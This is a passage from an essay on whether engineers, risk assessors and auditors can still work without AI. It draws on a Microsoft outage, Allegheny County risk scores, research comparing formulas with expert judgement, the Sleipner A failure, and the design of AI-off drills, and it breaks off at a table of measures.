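| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to roll out the change that contains the defect |
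| 12 November, 01:07 | After a routing problem, Teams traffic moves automatically to the gateways that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft has established that the problem is unavailable servers and not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Microsoft has reversed the faulty change on some of the servers |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Users can work again |
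| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

"Elevated load" was a natural first explanation and partly right, because the servers that still worked were overloaded with traffic from those that had failed. Microsoft needed three hours to distinguish the cause of the failures from the overload that followed, which is the same problem as finding the one failing pump behind sixty alarms.

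Looking first at the latest change, as engineers often do, would have misled them in this case, because the most recent changes were routine and the defect was more than three months old. Its age also made it harder to remove. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that the company's usual ways of undoing a change could not quickly reverse one already installed worldwide. Even a very recent cause can take time to find. In another Microsoft failure, described in W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, customers lost service in the same minute that maintenance on network devices began. Engineers started investigating a minute later but took between one and three hours to connect the outage to the maintenance.

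Containment also went badly. When a gateway server failed, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones, which made them more likely to fail too. According to Mint, the partitions that should have confined the trouble to one part of the network didn't. More than 80% of the North American servers had stopped responding at the worst point. Restored servers failed again when the waiting requests reached them, as the database did in the ticket example.

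Microsoft made the first partial reversal 15 hours after the outage began. IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage* (2026) reports an anonymous Reddit engineer's claim that the company spent 15 hours finding out what to reverse. The search must have taken less time, because the engineers had to identify the defect and prepare an update before the first reversal. Most of the remaining nine hours or so went on repairing servers, each of which needed five steps, including two restarts.

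The best evidence about the response comes from internal memos described in Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that engineers had worked in a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, which would average nearly eight a minute over 24 hours. They struggled to keep a shared picture of their hypotheses and decisions because the diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems. Even engineers with plenty of recent practice would find that difficult.

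So the outage is poor evidence that AI has eroded engineers' understanding. The scattered data, the age of the defect and the failed partitions could have slowed recovery even if the engineers had lost no skill. Load tests had also missed the defect because they used older hardware and different traffic. But a loss of understanding is still possible, since Microsoft denied only that AI caused the failure. Settling the question would require knowing how well the engineers understood these gateways a few years ago.

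Microsoft now wants to resolve such incidents worldwide within an hour, and Reuters reports that it plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems faster. Agents may well be good at pulling together scattered data. But the outage also disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If the diagnostic agents depend on the services they are meant to diagnose, they could fail in the same incident, and engineers would have to diagnose it without them.

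## Risk assessment without model scores

People who assess risks get much slower feedback than engineers who diagnose outages. An engineer who blames the wrong change soon finds out, because the site stays slow. Risk assessors decide which pump to inspect, which borrower to refuse or which family to visit before anything has gone wrong. They may wait months to learn whether they were right, and they may never learn if they leave a case alone. This makes the skill hard to acquire, even without AI, and makes its loss hard to notice.

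### What a risk score does

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect that a child is being harmed can phone a hotline, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The screener can look up hundreds of pieces of data about the family. In August 2016 the county also began giving screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the score in detail.

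The score does four tasks that a screener would otherwise do herself. It selects cues, the facts that help predict harm, from records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, and weighs them against each other. It also anchors the result to a base rate, which is how often the outcome happens among all cases. The county's model was trained on calls received between 2010 and 2014, so one alarming fact raises its estimate only as far as those cases justify. Finally, the score ranks cases against a cut-off. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of being removed from home, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

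A screener can use a model's risk score for years without knowing the base rate, because the score already accounts for it. If the score becomes unavailable, she needs to know the base rate to estimate the risk herself.

### Which pumps to inspect

In this invented example, a water company has 2,000 pumps, and 5% of them will fail this year. A certain vibration pattern appears in 60% of the pumps that will fail and in 15% of those that won't.

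| | Pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 345 | 1,655 | 2,000 |

Of the 345 pumps with the pattern, 60 will fail, which is 17%. The usual mistake is to say 60%, which is the share of failing pumps that have the pattern. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The pattern is four times as common in failing pumps as in sound ones, but sound pumps outnumber failing ones 19 to 1.

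An engineer can do this calculation without a table by using odds. The odds that any given pump will fail are 1 to 19. Seeing the pattern multiplies those odds by 60/15, or 4, which gives 4 to 19, or a 4 in 23 chance of failure.

The mistake can be expensive. If replacing a pump costs €8,000 and a breakdown costs €20,000, replacing it saves money only if the chance of failure is above 40%. An engineer who believes the 60% figure would spend €2.76 million replacing all 345 pumps to prevent breakdowns that would have cost €1.2 million.

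Base-rate neglect does less harm if the company only wants to know which pumps to inspect first, because pumps with the vibration pattern come first whether their chance of failure is 17% or 60%. But this order can be wrong when base rates differ between pumps. Suppose 20% of the oldest pumps and 1% of the newest fail each year, and the pattern is equally informative for both. An old pump without the pattern then has an 11% chance of failing, while a new pump with it has a 4% chance. Someone who looks only at the vibration would inspect the new pump first, even though the old one is more likely to fail.

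Most assessors also have more than one cue. Suppose half of the failing pumps and a fifth of the sound ones run hot. If heat and vibration occur independently within each group, the 2,000 pumps divide as follows.

| Signs | Pumps | Will fail | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration and heat | 87 | 30 | 34% |
| Vibration only | 258 | 30 | 12% |
| Heat only | 343 | 20 | 6% |
| Neither | 1,312 | 20 | 1.5% |

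If the company can inspect 200 pumps, it should inspect all 87 with both signs and 113 with vibration only. It would find about 43 of the 100 failing pumps, compared with 35 going by vibration alone and 10 choosing at random. If some breakdowns are worse than others, it should multiply each pump's chance of failing by the damage the breakdown would cause. A pump with a 6% chance of flooding a hospital may need inspecting before one that has a working spare and a 34% chance of failing.

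The table is right only if the two signs are separate pieces of evidence. If a worn bearing causes both, a hot pump that also vibrates is hardly more likely to fail than one that only vibrates, and the engineer has counted the same evidence twice. A model can learn from past failures that the two signs are related, but an engineer doing the sum by hand has to know this already.

### Auditors and their software

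Researchers have studied how software affects auditors, who assess risks for a living, since long before current AI systems. Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when professionals rely on a decision aid and how that reliance affects their judgement. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions. According to the first four, inexperienced people rely on an aid more, while experienced people rely on one mainly when the task is complex, they know the aid well and its process seems to match an expert's reasoning.

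The theory's fifth and sixth propositions are that an aid improves the decisions of users who are about as expert as the aid, and that it makes poor decisions more likely among novices. A novice still has to gather and interpret the inputs, and can't tell whether the output is reasonable. The last two propositions are that long use of an aid deskills its users and slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession.

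The seventh proposition, on deskilling, matters most for a fallback. Dowling, Leech and Moroney tested it in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008) with auditors from three large international firms. Without their firm's software, the auditors had to list the main business risks in an industry they knew. Those whose software normally gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks. Sutton and colleagues call the more supportive systems restrictive, meaning they take the user through a fixed series of steps.

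This suggests that the software weakened the auditors' ability to select cues, the first of the four jobs. But the auditors weren't randomly assigned to their software, and with only three firms, differences in recruitment or training could explain the result. Dowling and colleagues call the study exploratory. Listing an industry's risks is also only part of judging a particular client's risk.

Two experiments that Sutton and colleagues summarise make the result more believable. McCall and colleagues had some people learn management accounting with a computer system that made information easy to find, while others searched printed material. The computer group did better at first, but several weeks later, when neither group had anything to consult, it remembered less and did worse. Seow asked people to look for weaknesses in a company's safeguards against error and fraud. Novices whose system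 gave them more guidance missed weaknesses that it hadn't prompted them to look for. McCall's result looks like non-acquisition. Seow's may not be, because the participants still had their system and may have been able to find the weaknesses but didn't think to look.

Interviews support the same conclusion. *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) links weaker knowledge to dependence on decision aids and time spent using them. Sutton and colleagues also cite the Finnish accounting firm as a case of experts losing their skills, although some of its accountants had never learnt the work.

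Auditors who get more help from software do not necessarily pay less attention to risk. In *The Influence of Business-Process-Focused Audit Support Software on Analytical Procedures Judgments*, experienced auditors found more of the risks that researchers had planted in a case when they used software organised around the client's business activities than when they used software organised around types of transaction. The researchers did not test the auditors without the software, so the better layout may have helped them only while they had it.

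In a newer dissertation, Williams analysed more than 4,900 credit transactions and found that people relied less on a decision aid when its workings were more complex. They may have kept more skill if they did more of the thinking themselves, but the dissertation didn't test that.

### Screeners with the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County created a rare test of whether people can judge real cases when the risk scores are wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model scored some families using false information. Most of the scores that screeners saw were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the county began using the scores.

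The screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where that score was too low, but in only about 30% of the others. In the cases that should have come with an instruction to investigate, they sent an investigator about equally often whatever the screen showed, even if the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

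They were worse at disregarding scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases that came with the instruction and 57% of those that received it by mistake.

The investigators' findings supported the screeners. Among investigated cases scored 11 to 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

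The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They may simply have listened to the caller, read the records and reached their own view, as they would have to in a fallback. This is encouraging, but these screeners had learnt the job before the score existed and had used the score for 17 months at most. Like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's first automated plants, they already had the skills from doing the work without automation. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but their study can't answer that. The screeners could also still read the correct records, which they might not be able to do in an outage.

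The comparison also has a weakness. Some records changed after the call, for example when officials named a different adult as the person responsible for the harm, so a recalculated score could include facts that nobody knew when the screener decided. If an investigation uncovered those facts, the new score would agree with the decision to investigate partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

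The study also roughly shows what the county would lose without the score, even if nobody's skills had faded. Screeners investigated 58% of the cases that the model would have marked for investigation before they had the score, and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. The share of investigations that led to a new case being opened also rose, from 18% to 21%. Returning to unaided judgement would therefore probably mean missing more of the serious cases, and practice alone would not fix that, because the screeners of 2015 were in full practice.

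### The case for a paper scorecard

A simple formula on paper might be a better fallback than human judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared people's own predictions with those from formulas or statistical tables. In each of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the people.

The larger count in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies comparing people's predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 64 studies, the people did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Doing better meant a difference at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the people had all the information used in the formula and more. Their experience made little or no difference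 to how they compared with the formula, which weakens the case for protecting a fallback by keeping experts in practice.

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of was between three prison psychiatrists and what amounts to a paper scorecard. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 released prisoners and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

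Even the choice of weights matters little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares two ways of predicting how professors would rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, while an equally weighted combination of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college correlated 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the other four studies that Dawes compares. Many plants have too few failures to benefit from calculated weights, which Dawes says do better than equal ones only when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for each cue.

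The water company could give each pump one point for vibration and one for heat. If it inspected the 87 pumps with two points and chose the other 113 at random from those with one, it would find about 39 failing pumps, compared with 43 if it inspected pumps in the best possible order. Giving two points for vibration instead of one would produce that order. A new employee could use this scorecard on her first day, and staff wouldn't need to stay in practice to use it.

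Dawes also describes a test in which Libby gave 43 bank loan officers financial figures for 60 firms and asked them to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. However, the officers knew that exactly half the firms would fail, so the test had given them the base rate and the cut-off. Real lenders have neither, and most of their borrowers stay solvent. An officer could do well in Libby's test and still make the mistake of reading 17% as 60%.

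This research makes a strong case for scorecards, but it has gaps. Grove and Meehl looked only at health and human behaviour, including bankruptcies, and not at machinery. The studies also compared formulas with people who were used to judging for themselves. They didn't test people who had come to depend on a sophisticated score and then had to use a simple one. Such people might judge worse unaided than the people in those studies, which would strengthen the case for a scorecard, but they might also fill it in badly.

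### What people still have to do

People have to choose the cues on a scorecard and record them for each case. Dawes thinks people are good at both and bad only at combining the results. In one study he describes, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded several features of each sample and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the recorded features did. Harford (2026) similarly says in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that some expertise has already gone into choosing the variables.

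Heavy use of decision support may weaken experts' ability to choose the cues for a scorecard. If the study by Dowling and colleagues is right, auditors with more supportive software get worse at knowing which risks to look for, and a scorecard depends on that knowledge. But an organisation needs to choose its cues only once, and can do so while its experts still have their skills. Recording the cues is harder to settle in advance, because someone has to do it for every case.

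Suppose the AI used to recognise the vibration pattern, and an unpractised inspector now has to find it on a chart. She sees it in only 45% of the failing pumps and in 25% of the sound ones. She would mark 520 pumps, of which 45 will fail. A marked pump would then have a 9% chance of failing, rather than the 17% the card was designed for. Inspecting 200 of the marked pumps would find about 17 failing ones, half as many as before. Nobody would notice the drop until the failures came in, because the card still looks the same.

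A company could avoid much of this problem by choosing cues that need little interpretation, such as a reading above a fixed limit on a vibration meter. The bankruptcy ratio worked partly because accountants had already produced the numbers. Such cues are harder to find when the evidence is a tissue sample, a frightened caller or a noise from a gearbox. These cases depend more on the assessor's skill, and a scorecard offers less protection against losing it.

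People also have to notice when the card no longer applies. The biographical article *Paul Meehl* recounts his example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when the person using it knows he has just broken his leg. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information and so should rarely overrule a formula. Engineers may have it more often. If someone replaced a pump's bearings yesterday, last month's vibration reading is of little use for judging their condition. But an assessor who makes such exceptions in a third of cases is back to unaided judgement.

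A pre-filled form can make people less likely to notice a change in risk. Majors's *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes earlier research in which auditors were more likely to keep last year's risk rating if it was already on the form, even when the risk had changed. If an organisation loses its AI, giving staff blank forms would probably be safer than asking them to update a printout of the last scores, though it would be slower.

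Slower changes take less insight to spot, because a clerk can look for them by counting failures. The water company expects about 25 failures every three months. If it has 50, something has changed, even if no engineer has noticed anything odd about a particular pump. Grove and Meehl recommend this kind of record for checking whether a formula works in a new place, and note that a trainee could keep it.

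Choosing the cut-off takes a different kind of judgement. If the company has enough inspectors for 200 pumps, it inspects the 200 with the most points and doesn't need to know any pump's chance of failure. Dawes argues that most social choices are like this, and the hotline seems to have been too, since the county investigated about as many cases as its staff could handle. But an engineer can't tell from a score of two points whether to replace a pump, because that depends on whether the pump's chance of failure is above 40%. To decide, she needs the base rate and the costs, and she has to do a calculation she may not have done since the AI arrived. The company can print the answer on the card, but somebody has to update it when the costs or the failure rate change.

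Staff also have to be willing to use the card. Dawes recalls a hospital that dropped a formula for diagnosing patients because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have outperformed it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from a data test if they hadn't helped to develop it. People who first see a scorecard on the day their AI fails may treat it the same way. Helping to write it beforehand might make them trust it more, and would give them some practice in choosing cues.

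A scorecard is least useful for something new. If the company buys a type of pump that nobody has run before, it has no past failures to use for setting a base rate or choosing cues, so its engineers have to start from what they know about how pumps work.

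## Judgement from first principles

Engineers who have no past failures to learn from can still use physics. In a first-principles check, an engineer makes a rough independent calculation from physical laws or basic facts to judge whether an answer is plausible. She decides which quantities matter and estimates their size. Then she checks the units, works out what would happen at the extremes, and rejects any answer that can't be true.

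The mathematics is rarely difficult. Gainsburg (2007), in *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers*, observed engineers at two firms and found that most of the mathematics they used every day was what American schools teach by about the age of 15. Gainsburg described their attitude to mathematics as "skeptical reverence", meaning that they relied on it but knew its limits. It is harder to decide what to calculate and when to disbelieve the result. *A taxonomy of emerging engineering modeling judgment*, based on 34 interviews with students, lists overriding a calculated answer as a separate skill, alongside making assumptions and judging whether they are reasonable.

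Recalling a procedure is a different skill from judging from first principles. A procedure records somebody's conclusions about a situation they foresaw, and people can follow it without knowing the reasons behind it. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes Robert Mann, a leader in engineering-design education, who argues that designers never know the sequence of steps at the start. If they did, he says, a computer could do the whole job. Modern AI can work without a fixed sequence, so the lack of one no longer protects design from automation. But procedures still have the gaps that Bainbridge described, and first-principles judgement matters most in the situations they don't cover.

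### A vessel that loses its cooling

In this invented example, a vessel in the chemical plant holds 10,000 kg of water and receives 500 kW of heat. Its cooling fails when the water is 20 °C below its temperature limit. The AI reports that the operators have four hours to restore the cooling.

Warming a kilogram of water by 1 K takes 4.18 kilojoules (kJ), and 500 kW means 500 kJ every second. The time left is therefore

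10,000 × 4.18 × 20 / 500 = 1,672 seconds, or about 28 minutes

Checking the units and the extremes catches mistakes. The numerator is in kilojoules and the denominator is in kilojoules per second, so the answer is in seconds. An operator who read 1,672 as minutes would think she had more than a day. If she multiplied by 500 instead of dividing, her answer would wrongly imply that more heat gives her more time.

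She can also work backwards from the AI's answer. In four hours the vessel would receive 7.2 million kJ, enough to warm the water by 172 K if it stayed liquid. For the AI to be right, the vessel would have to hold about 86 tonnes of water, receive only 58 kW, or still be losing almost 90% of the heat. She can look up the first two and check the third on her instruments. The AI might be right if a backup cooling system has started without her noticing. Until she knows that it has, she should plan for 28 minutes.

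The estimate leaves out several things. The table adds them one at a time, again with invented values.

| What the estimate leaves out | Time left |
|---|---|
| Nothing else matters | 28 minutes |
| The vessel's 2,000 kg of steel warms up too | 29 minutes |
| 25 kW escapes through the walls | 29 minutes |
| Only half the water mixes, and it takes all the heat | 14 minutes |
| A reaction produces the heat, and doubles its output with every 10 K | 15 minutes |

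Ignoring the steel and the escaping heat only makes her hurry slightly more than she needs to, but ignoring poor mixing or a reaction that speeds up could be disastrous. None of these corrections brings the answer anywhere near four hours, so she can use the rough estimate to reject the AI's figure, but not to conclude that she can safely wait 25 minutes.

A procedure could mislead her here as well. Suppose the plant's instructions allow 30 minutes to restart the cooling. That figure dates from when the process produced 400 kW and the vessel took nearly 35 minutes to reach its limit. The plant has since raised its output, so an operator who remembers the instructions perfectly could let the vessel pass its limit two minutes before the deadline.

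### The loss of Sleipner A

The 1991 failure of the Sleipner A platform's base shows both how engineers can miss an implausible answer and how they can fall back on hand calculation. It involved ordinary engineering software, not AI. Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), a shortened version of a 1997 paper, describes how the base failed. Collins and Vecchio had investigated the failure for the engineering firm responsible for the design.

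The base was a cluster of 24 large cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells where their walls met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. One tricell wall gave way when the water pressing on it was about 65 metres deep. The pumps couldn't keep up, and the base sank about 18 minutes later, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

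The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in them. At the ends of the tricell walls, the analysis underestimated the shear, which is the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the owner's investigation, puts the error at 47%. Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004) gives 43%, and NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) gives about 45%.

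NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use computer simulation, shows that a short hand calculation is enough to find this shear. Water presses evenly along the wall, and both ends are alike, so each end carries half the load. In NAFEMS's simplified layout, the wall is five metres long. Under 65 metres of seawater, the pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. Each end of a strip one metre high therefore carries 650 × 5 / 2, or about 1,600 kilonewtons. An analysis that came out 45% too low would have given about 900 kilonewtons.

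This check would have exposed the faulty analysis, but it might not have saved the platform. The designers also needed to know how much shear the wall could bear, and the Norwegian design code of 1977 overestimated its strength. According to Collins and colleagues, the wall was designed for 70 metres of water and needed to withstand 105 to have a proper margin. By the code's rules, it would have failed at 120 metres, almost twice the pressure at which it actually failed. If the 120-metre figure assumes the correct shear, an engineer could have calculated the load correctly by hand, applied the code, and still approved the wall.

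The failed section also had no stirrups, the steel ties that help concrete resist shear, although there were some just below it. Extending them upwards would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, enough to survive the lowering but not to provide the full margin.

### Why nobody caught it

The software picked out critical places for engineers to check by hand. It missed the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the load and overestimated the strength. The quality assurance procedures, which Collins and colleagues call expensive and very formal, missed the errors too. The choice of what to check therefore needs to be independent of the software, as well as the arithmetic. Operators who examine only the alarms that an AI ranks highest can likewise miss a serious problem that it ranks too low, however well they examine the others.

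A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. Wackers considers this hindsight and argues that there was no error by the standards of the time. The outside verifier did raise concerns about irregular blocks in the computer model. The design team reviewed the blocks, proposed correcting some, and left those in the tricells unchanged. The angles of the tricell blocks were 13 and 26 degrees off square, and according to the team's handbook, results should be good up to 45 degrees.

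Wackers is persuasive about the irregular blocks, but less so about the missing hand calculation. According to NAFEMS, the engineers apparently didn't make one for this wall. In the 1970s, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, had found cracks in the tricell corners of an earlier platform. It believed it had solved that problem, but it still knew these corners were a weak point and had good reason to check them separately. The calculation was easy, but it took skill to know where to do it.

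The accident also doesn't show that computers can't do this work. A more realistic program from the University of Toronto predicted that the wall would fail at 62 metres, very close to what happened, although Collins's colleagues ran it afterwards, when they knew which wall had failed.

### Designing the replacement by hand

Correcting the software would take a long time, and the lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. Collins and colleagues report that the designers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

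Wackers gives hand methods a smaller part. He writes that the new base largely followed the original design, with thicker walls and better tricell corners, and that engineers used manual calculations to check the computer analysis. Only Collins and colleagues describe a complete fallback to hand calculation. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. Collins and Vecchio had worked with the designers, whereas Wackers interviewed engineers and read internal reports about a decade later.

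The fallback succeeded. The new platform left for the gas field in June 1993, and deliveries began on time. But the engineers didn't rely on calculation alone. Lindberg says they used much more reinforcing steel, and Wackers says they ran full-scale tests before increasing the load. Extra material can make up for a rough method, but here only to a point, because a base with very thick walls wouldn't float.

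The designers also had an existing layout and 19 months to finish the job, whereas an operator with 28 minutes must already be able to do the calculation. The methods were only 20 years old, so some people who had used them may still have been working. The published accounts don't record who did the calculations or how much practice they had.

### How engineers learn this judgement

Engineers build judgement by making predictions, finding out where they were wrong, and working out why. Suppose a trainee calculates that the vessel will take 28 minutes to reach its limit. During a supervised test, the top of the vessel reaches it in 14. An experienced colleague explains that the stirrer runs off the same power supply as the cooling pump, so the water stopped mixing. The next time she estimates, she asks what else stops when the pump does. She would have learnt much less if she had seen the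 right answer before making her own estimate, or had never heard the result.

Prevatt (2026), a professor of civil engineering, puts most weight on consequences in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*. He argues that engineers need to follow a project from design through construction and see how it performs. Rustell (2026), in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, stresses supervised routine work, in which experienced engineers explain the reasons as well as the steps. In his example, every calculation for a retaining wall is correct, but an engineer distrusts the ground in some site photographs. She remembers a similar site and asks for more boreholes, which reveal water that the first survey missed. Calculating from physical laws would not have led her to look for it. She needed memories of particular cases, which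 take longer to acquire than knowledge of those laws.

Two senior software engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) similarly admit that they were overconfident early in their careers. They wanted to own everything and build complicated systems until they learned from their failures. The seniors formed the instincts they now use to direct AI before they had access to it.

But apprenticeship has never been completely reliable. Prevatt notes that research after a 1970 tornado in Lubbock, Texas, found practical ways to make houses withstand extreme winds, yet builders in tornado-prone areas still build houses with the same weaknesses. Feedback that takes decades is easy to ignore. The Sleipner team had learnt their trade without AI and belonged to what Wackers calls one of Norway's top groups of experts in offshore concrete. NAFEMS cites the engineer Henry Petroski's observation that major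 bridge failures come about 30 years apart, perhaps because one generation fails to pass its lessons to the next. There are few such failures, so the regular interval may be a coincidence.

### When AI takes the junior work

Prevatt lists load calculations, connection checks and checks against building codes among the structured tasks that suit AI best. Junior engineers have traditionally learnt from such work, and if AI does it, they probably won't acquire the skills. Rustell wants AI to take over checking calculations for consistency, which he calls information processing, but on the same page he names checking calculations as one of the ways engineers learn judgement.

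When AI does the calculations, junior engineers can miss the chance to learn from them, even if a senior engineer still checks everything. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior and to check its work as they would a graduate's. This is sensible advice about quality, but a graduate who makes a mistake and hears why may one day be able to check other people's work. When a senior engineer corrects an AI's calculation, no junior learns from the correction unless the firm involves one.

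The guidance does leave engineers some practice, because it tells them to ask the model for formulas and references and then do the calculation themselves. It bases this rule partly on language models' unreliability at arithmetic and quotes a ChatGPT answer from June 2025, so that reason may already be out of date. Firms could then drop the rule just when it had become useful mainly for training. The Institution's other rule is less dated. It says that on projects needing an independent check, the checker shouldn't use the same underlying model as the designer, because both could share its blind spots.

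A shortage of junior jobs and a loss of skills are separate problems, though people often treat the first as evidence of the second. In this invented example, a firm's juniors together did 1,000 hand checks a year, and AI cuts this to 400 in one of two ways.

| | Juniors | Hand checks per junior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The firm hires fewer juniors | 4 | 100 | 400 |
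| The firm hires as before, and AI does most checks | 10 | 40 | 400 |

Employment figures would show a 60% fall if the firm hired fewer juniors, but no change if it kept all ten and gave most of their work to AI. If it hires fewer, it will later be short of senior engineers, but the ones it has will be as well trained as before. If it keeps all ten, it will have enough people with the right job titles, but they will have had less than half the practice. Hiring can also fall because clients postpone projects, so a fall doesn't by itself show that AI has replaced anyone.

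Prevatt and Rustell give experienced opinions about what will happen, without hiring figures or tests of skill to support them. Rustell also runs a company that sells AI to engineers. Heyne Tillett Steel, an engineering consultancy, also warns that AI can "shortcut the formative experiences that develop good engineers", and says it encourages younger staff to develop their own understanding before they automate. A firm that profits from automation has little reason to invent this worry, but the worry alone doesn't show that engineers are losing skills.

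Some direct evidence about skill comes from software, where Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learnt less with AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) followed software engineering students through a project. Many began with little knowledge of web development and relied on AI, but one reported using it less in the second phase, after gaining confidence with the basics. This suggests that early reliance doesn't have to be permanent. But it is a student's own report, and a confident student may still be unable to spot a wrong answer.

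### Whether AI could teach it faster

AI might also teach engineers better than the apprenticeship it replaces. A junior engineer may wait years to find out how a design performs, and may never see a vessel lose its cooling. An AI tutor could give her 50 such cases in a week, ask for her estimate each time, and immediately explain what she left out. It could vary the mixing and the heat until she learnt which omissions are dangerous. It would also be more patient than a busy senior engineer, who may not teach well.

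This seems quite plausible for the vessel calculation, where physics determines the answer. The design of the tutor would matter a great deal. The tutoring version of GPT-4 in Bastani and colleagues' trial only reduced the harm to learning, and the trial didn't show that it taught students faster than a person could. Rustell suggests having graduates do their own check before they see the AI's answer, or explain why an AI's answer is right. Either would keep the prediction that makes the correction useful while letting the firm continue to use AI.

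The argument is weaker for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which contractors cut corners or what a bad site looks like. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) goes further and states that engineers can't acquire physical intuition through digital tools alone. That may be too strong, since pilots learn a lot in simulators. But a simulator can teach only the behaviour that its designers understood. Even with excellent feedback, an AI tutor that relied on the 1977 Norwegian code would have wrongly taught engineers that the tricell wall could withstand 120 metres of water.

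The Norwegian engineers learnt the true figure from the accident, but full-scale tests like those they later used could have taught them it and cost less. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for software that automatically warns of possible errors and for renewed emphasis on teaching basic structural mechanics. An AI tutor could help teach the mechanics, leaving supervisors more time for site visits and tests. If a firm instead used the time saved to hire fewer supervisors, it would lose the part of apprenticeship that AI is least able to replace.

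## How to test whether the skills survive

An organisation can run drills with the AI switched off to find out whether its staff could still do the work without it. These drills need more care than fire drills, because it can be hard to tell whether staff succeeded through skill or luck.

### Running an AI-off drill

Suppose the chemical plant wants to know whether its operators can still handle a failed cooling pump without the AI. It first has to set a specific task and safe limit, such as "find the cause of the alarms and restore cooling within 28 minutes, before the vessel gets too hot." A goal like "cope without the AI" is too vague for anyone to fail. The plant should write the standard down before the test, because afterwards it is easy to excuse a crew that took 35 minutes.

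A simulator is the safest place for the drill, because trainers can simulate a pump failure without endangering anyone. A plant without one can use low-risk work, such as ranking next month's routine inspections without risk scores. The AI can keep running where only a supervisor sees its output, so that the supervisor can step in if the staff are about to skip something urgent. But the AI may be wrong too, so its ranking is a poor standard for grading the staff. It is better to include past cases whose outcomes the plant already knows.

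Trainers should then switch off the AI without warning, because operators who hear about the drill a week ahead will practise for it. A drill with notice is a fair test of a planned withdrawal, like the one OpenAI announced for Cursor, but not of an outage. People in a simulator always know they are being watched, so trainers can run several ordinary sessions with the AI and switch it off partway through one. They should still tell anyone who needs to know for safety, and agree on who may stop the drill.

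A blank screen is the easiest failure to recognise. In a harder test, the AI stays on but identifies the wrong pump as faulty, and the operators have to notice the error. Casner and colleagues ran a similar test on airline pilots by secretly disabling the fault warnings.

The crew tested should be whoever is on the rota. If Tuesday's night shift is a veteran and a newcomer, the plant's managers need to know how those two would do together, and how the newcomer would do if the veteran were ill.

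### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
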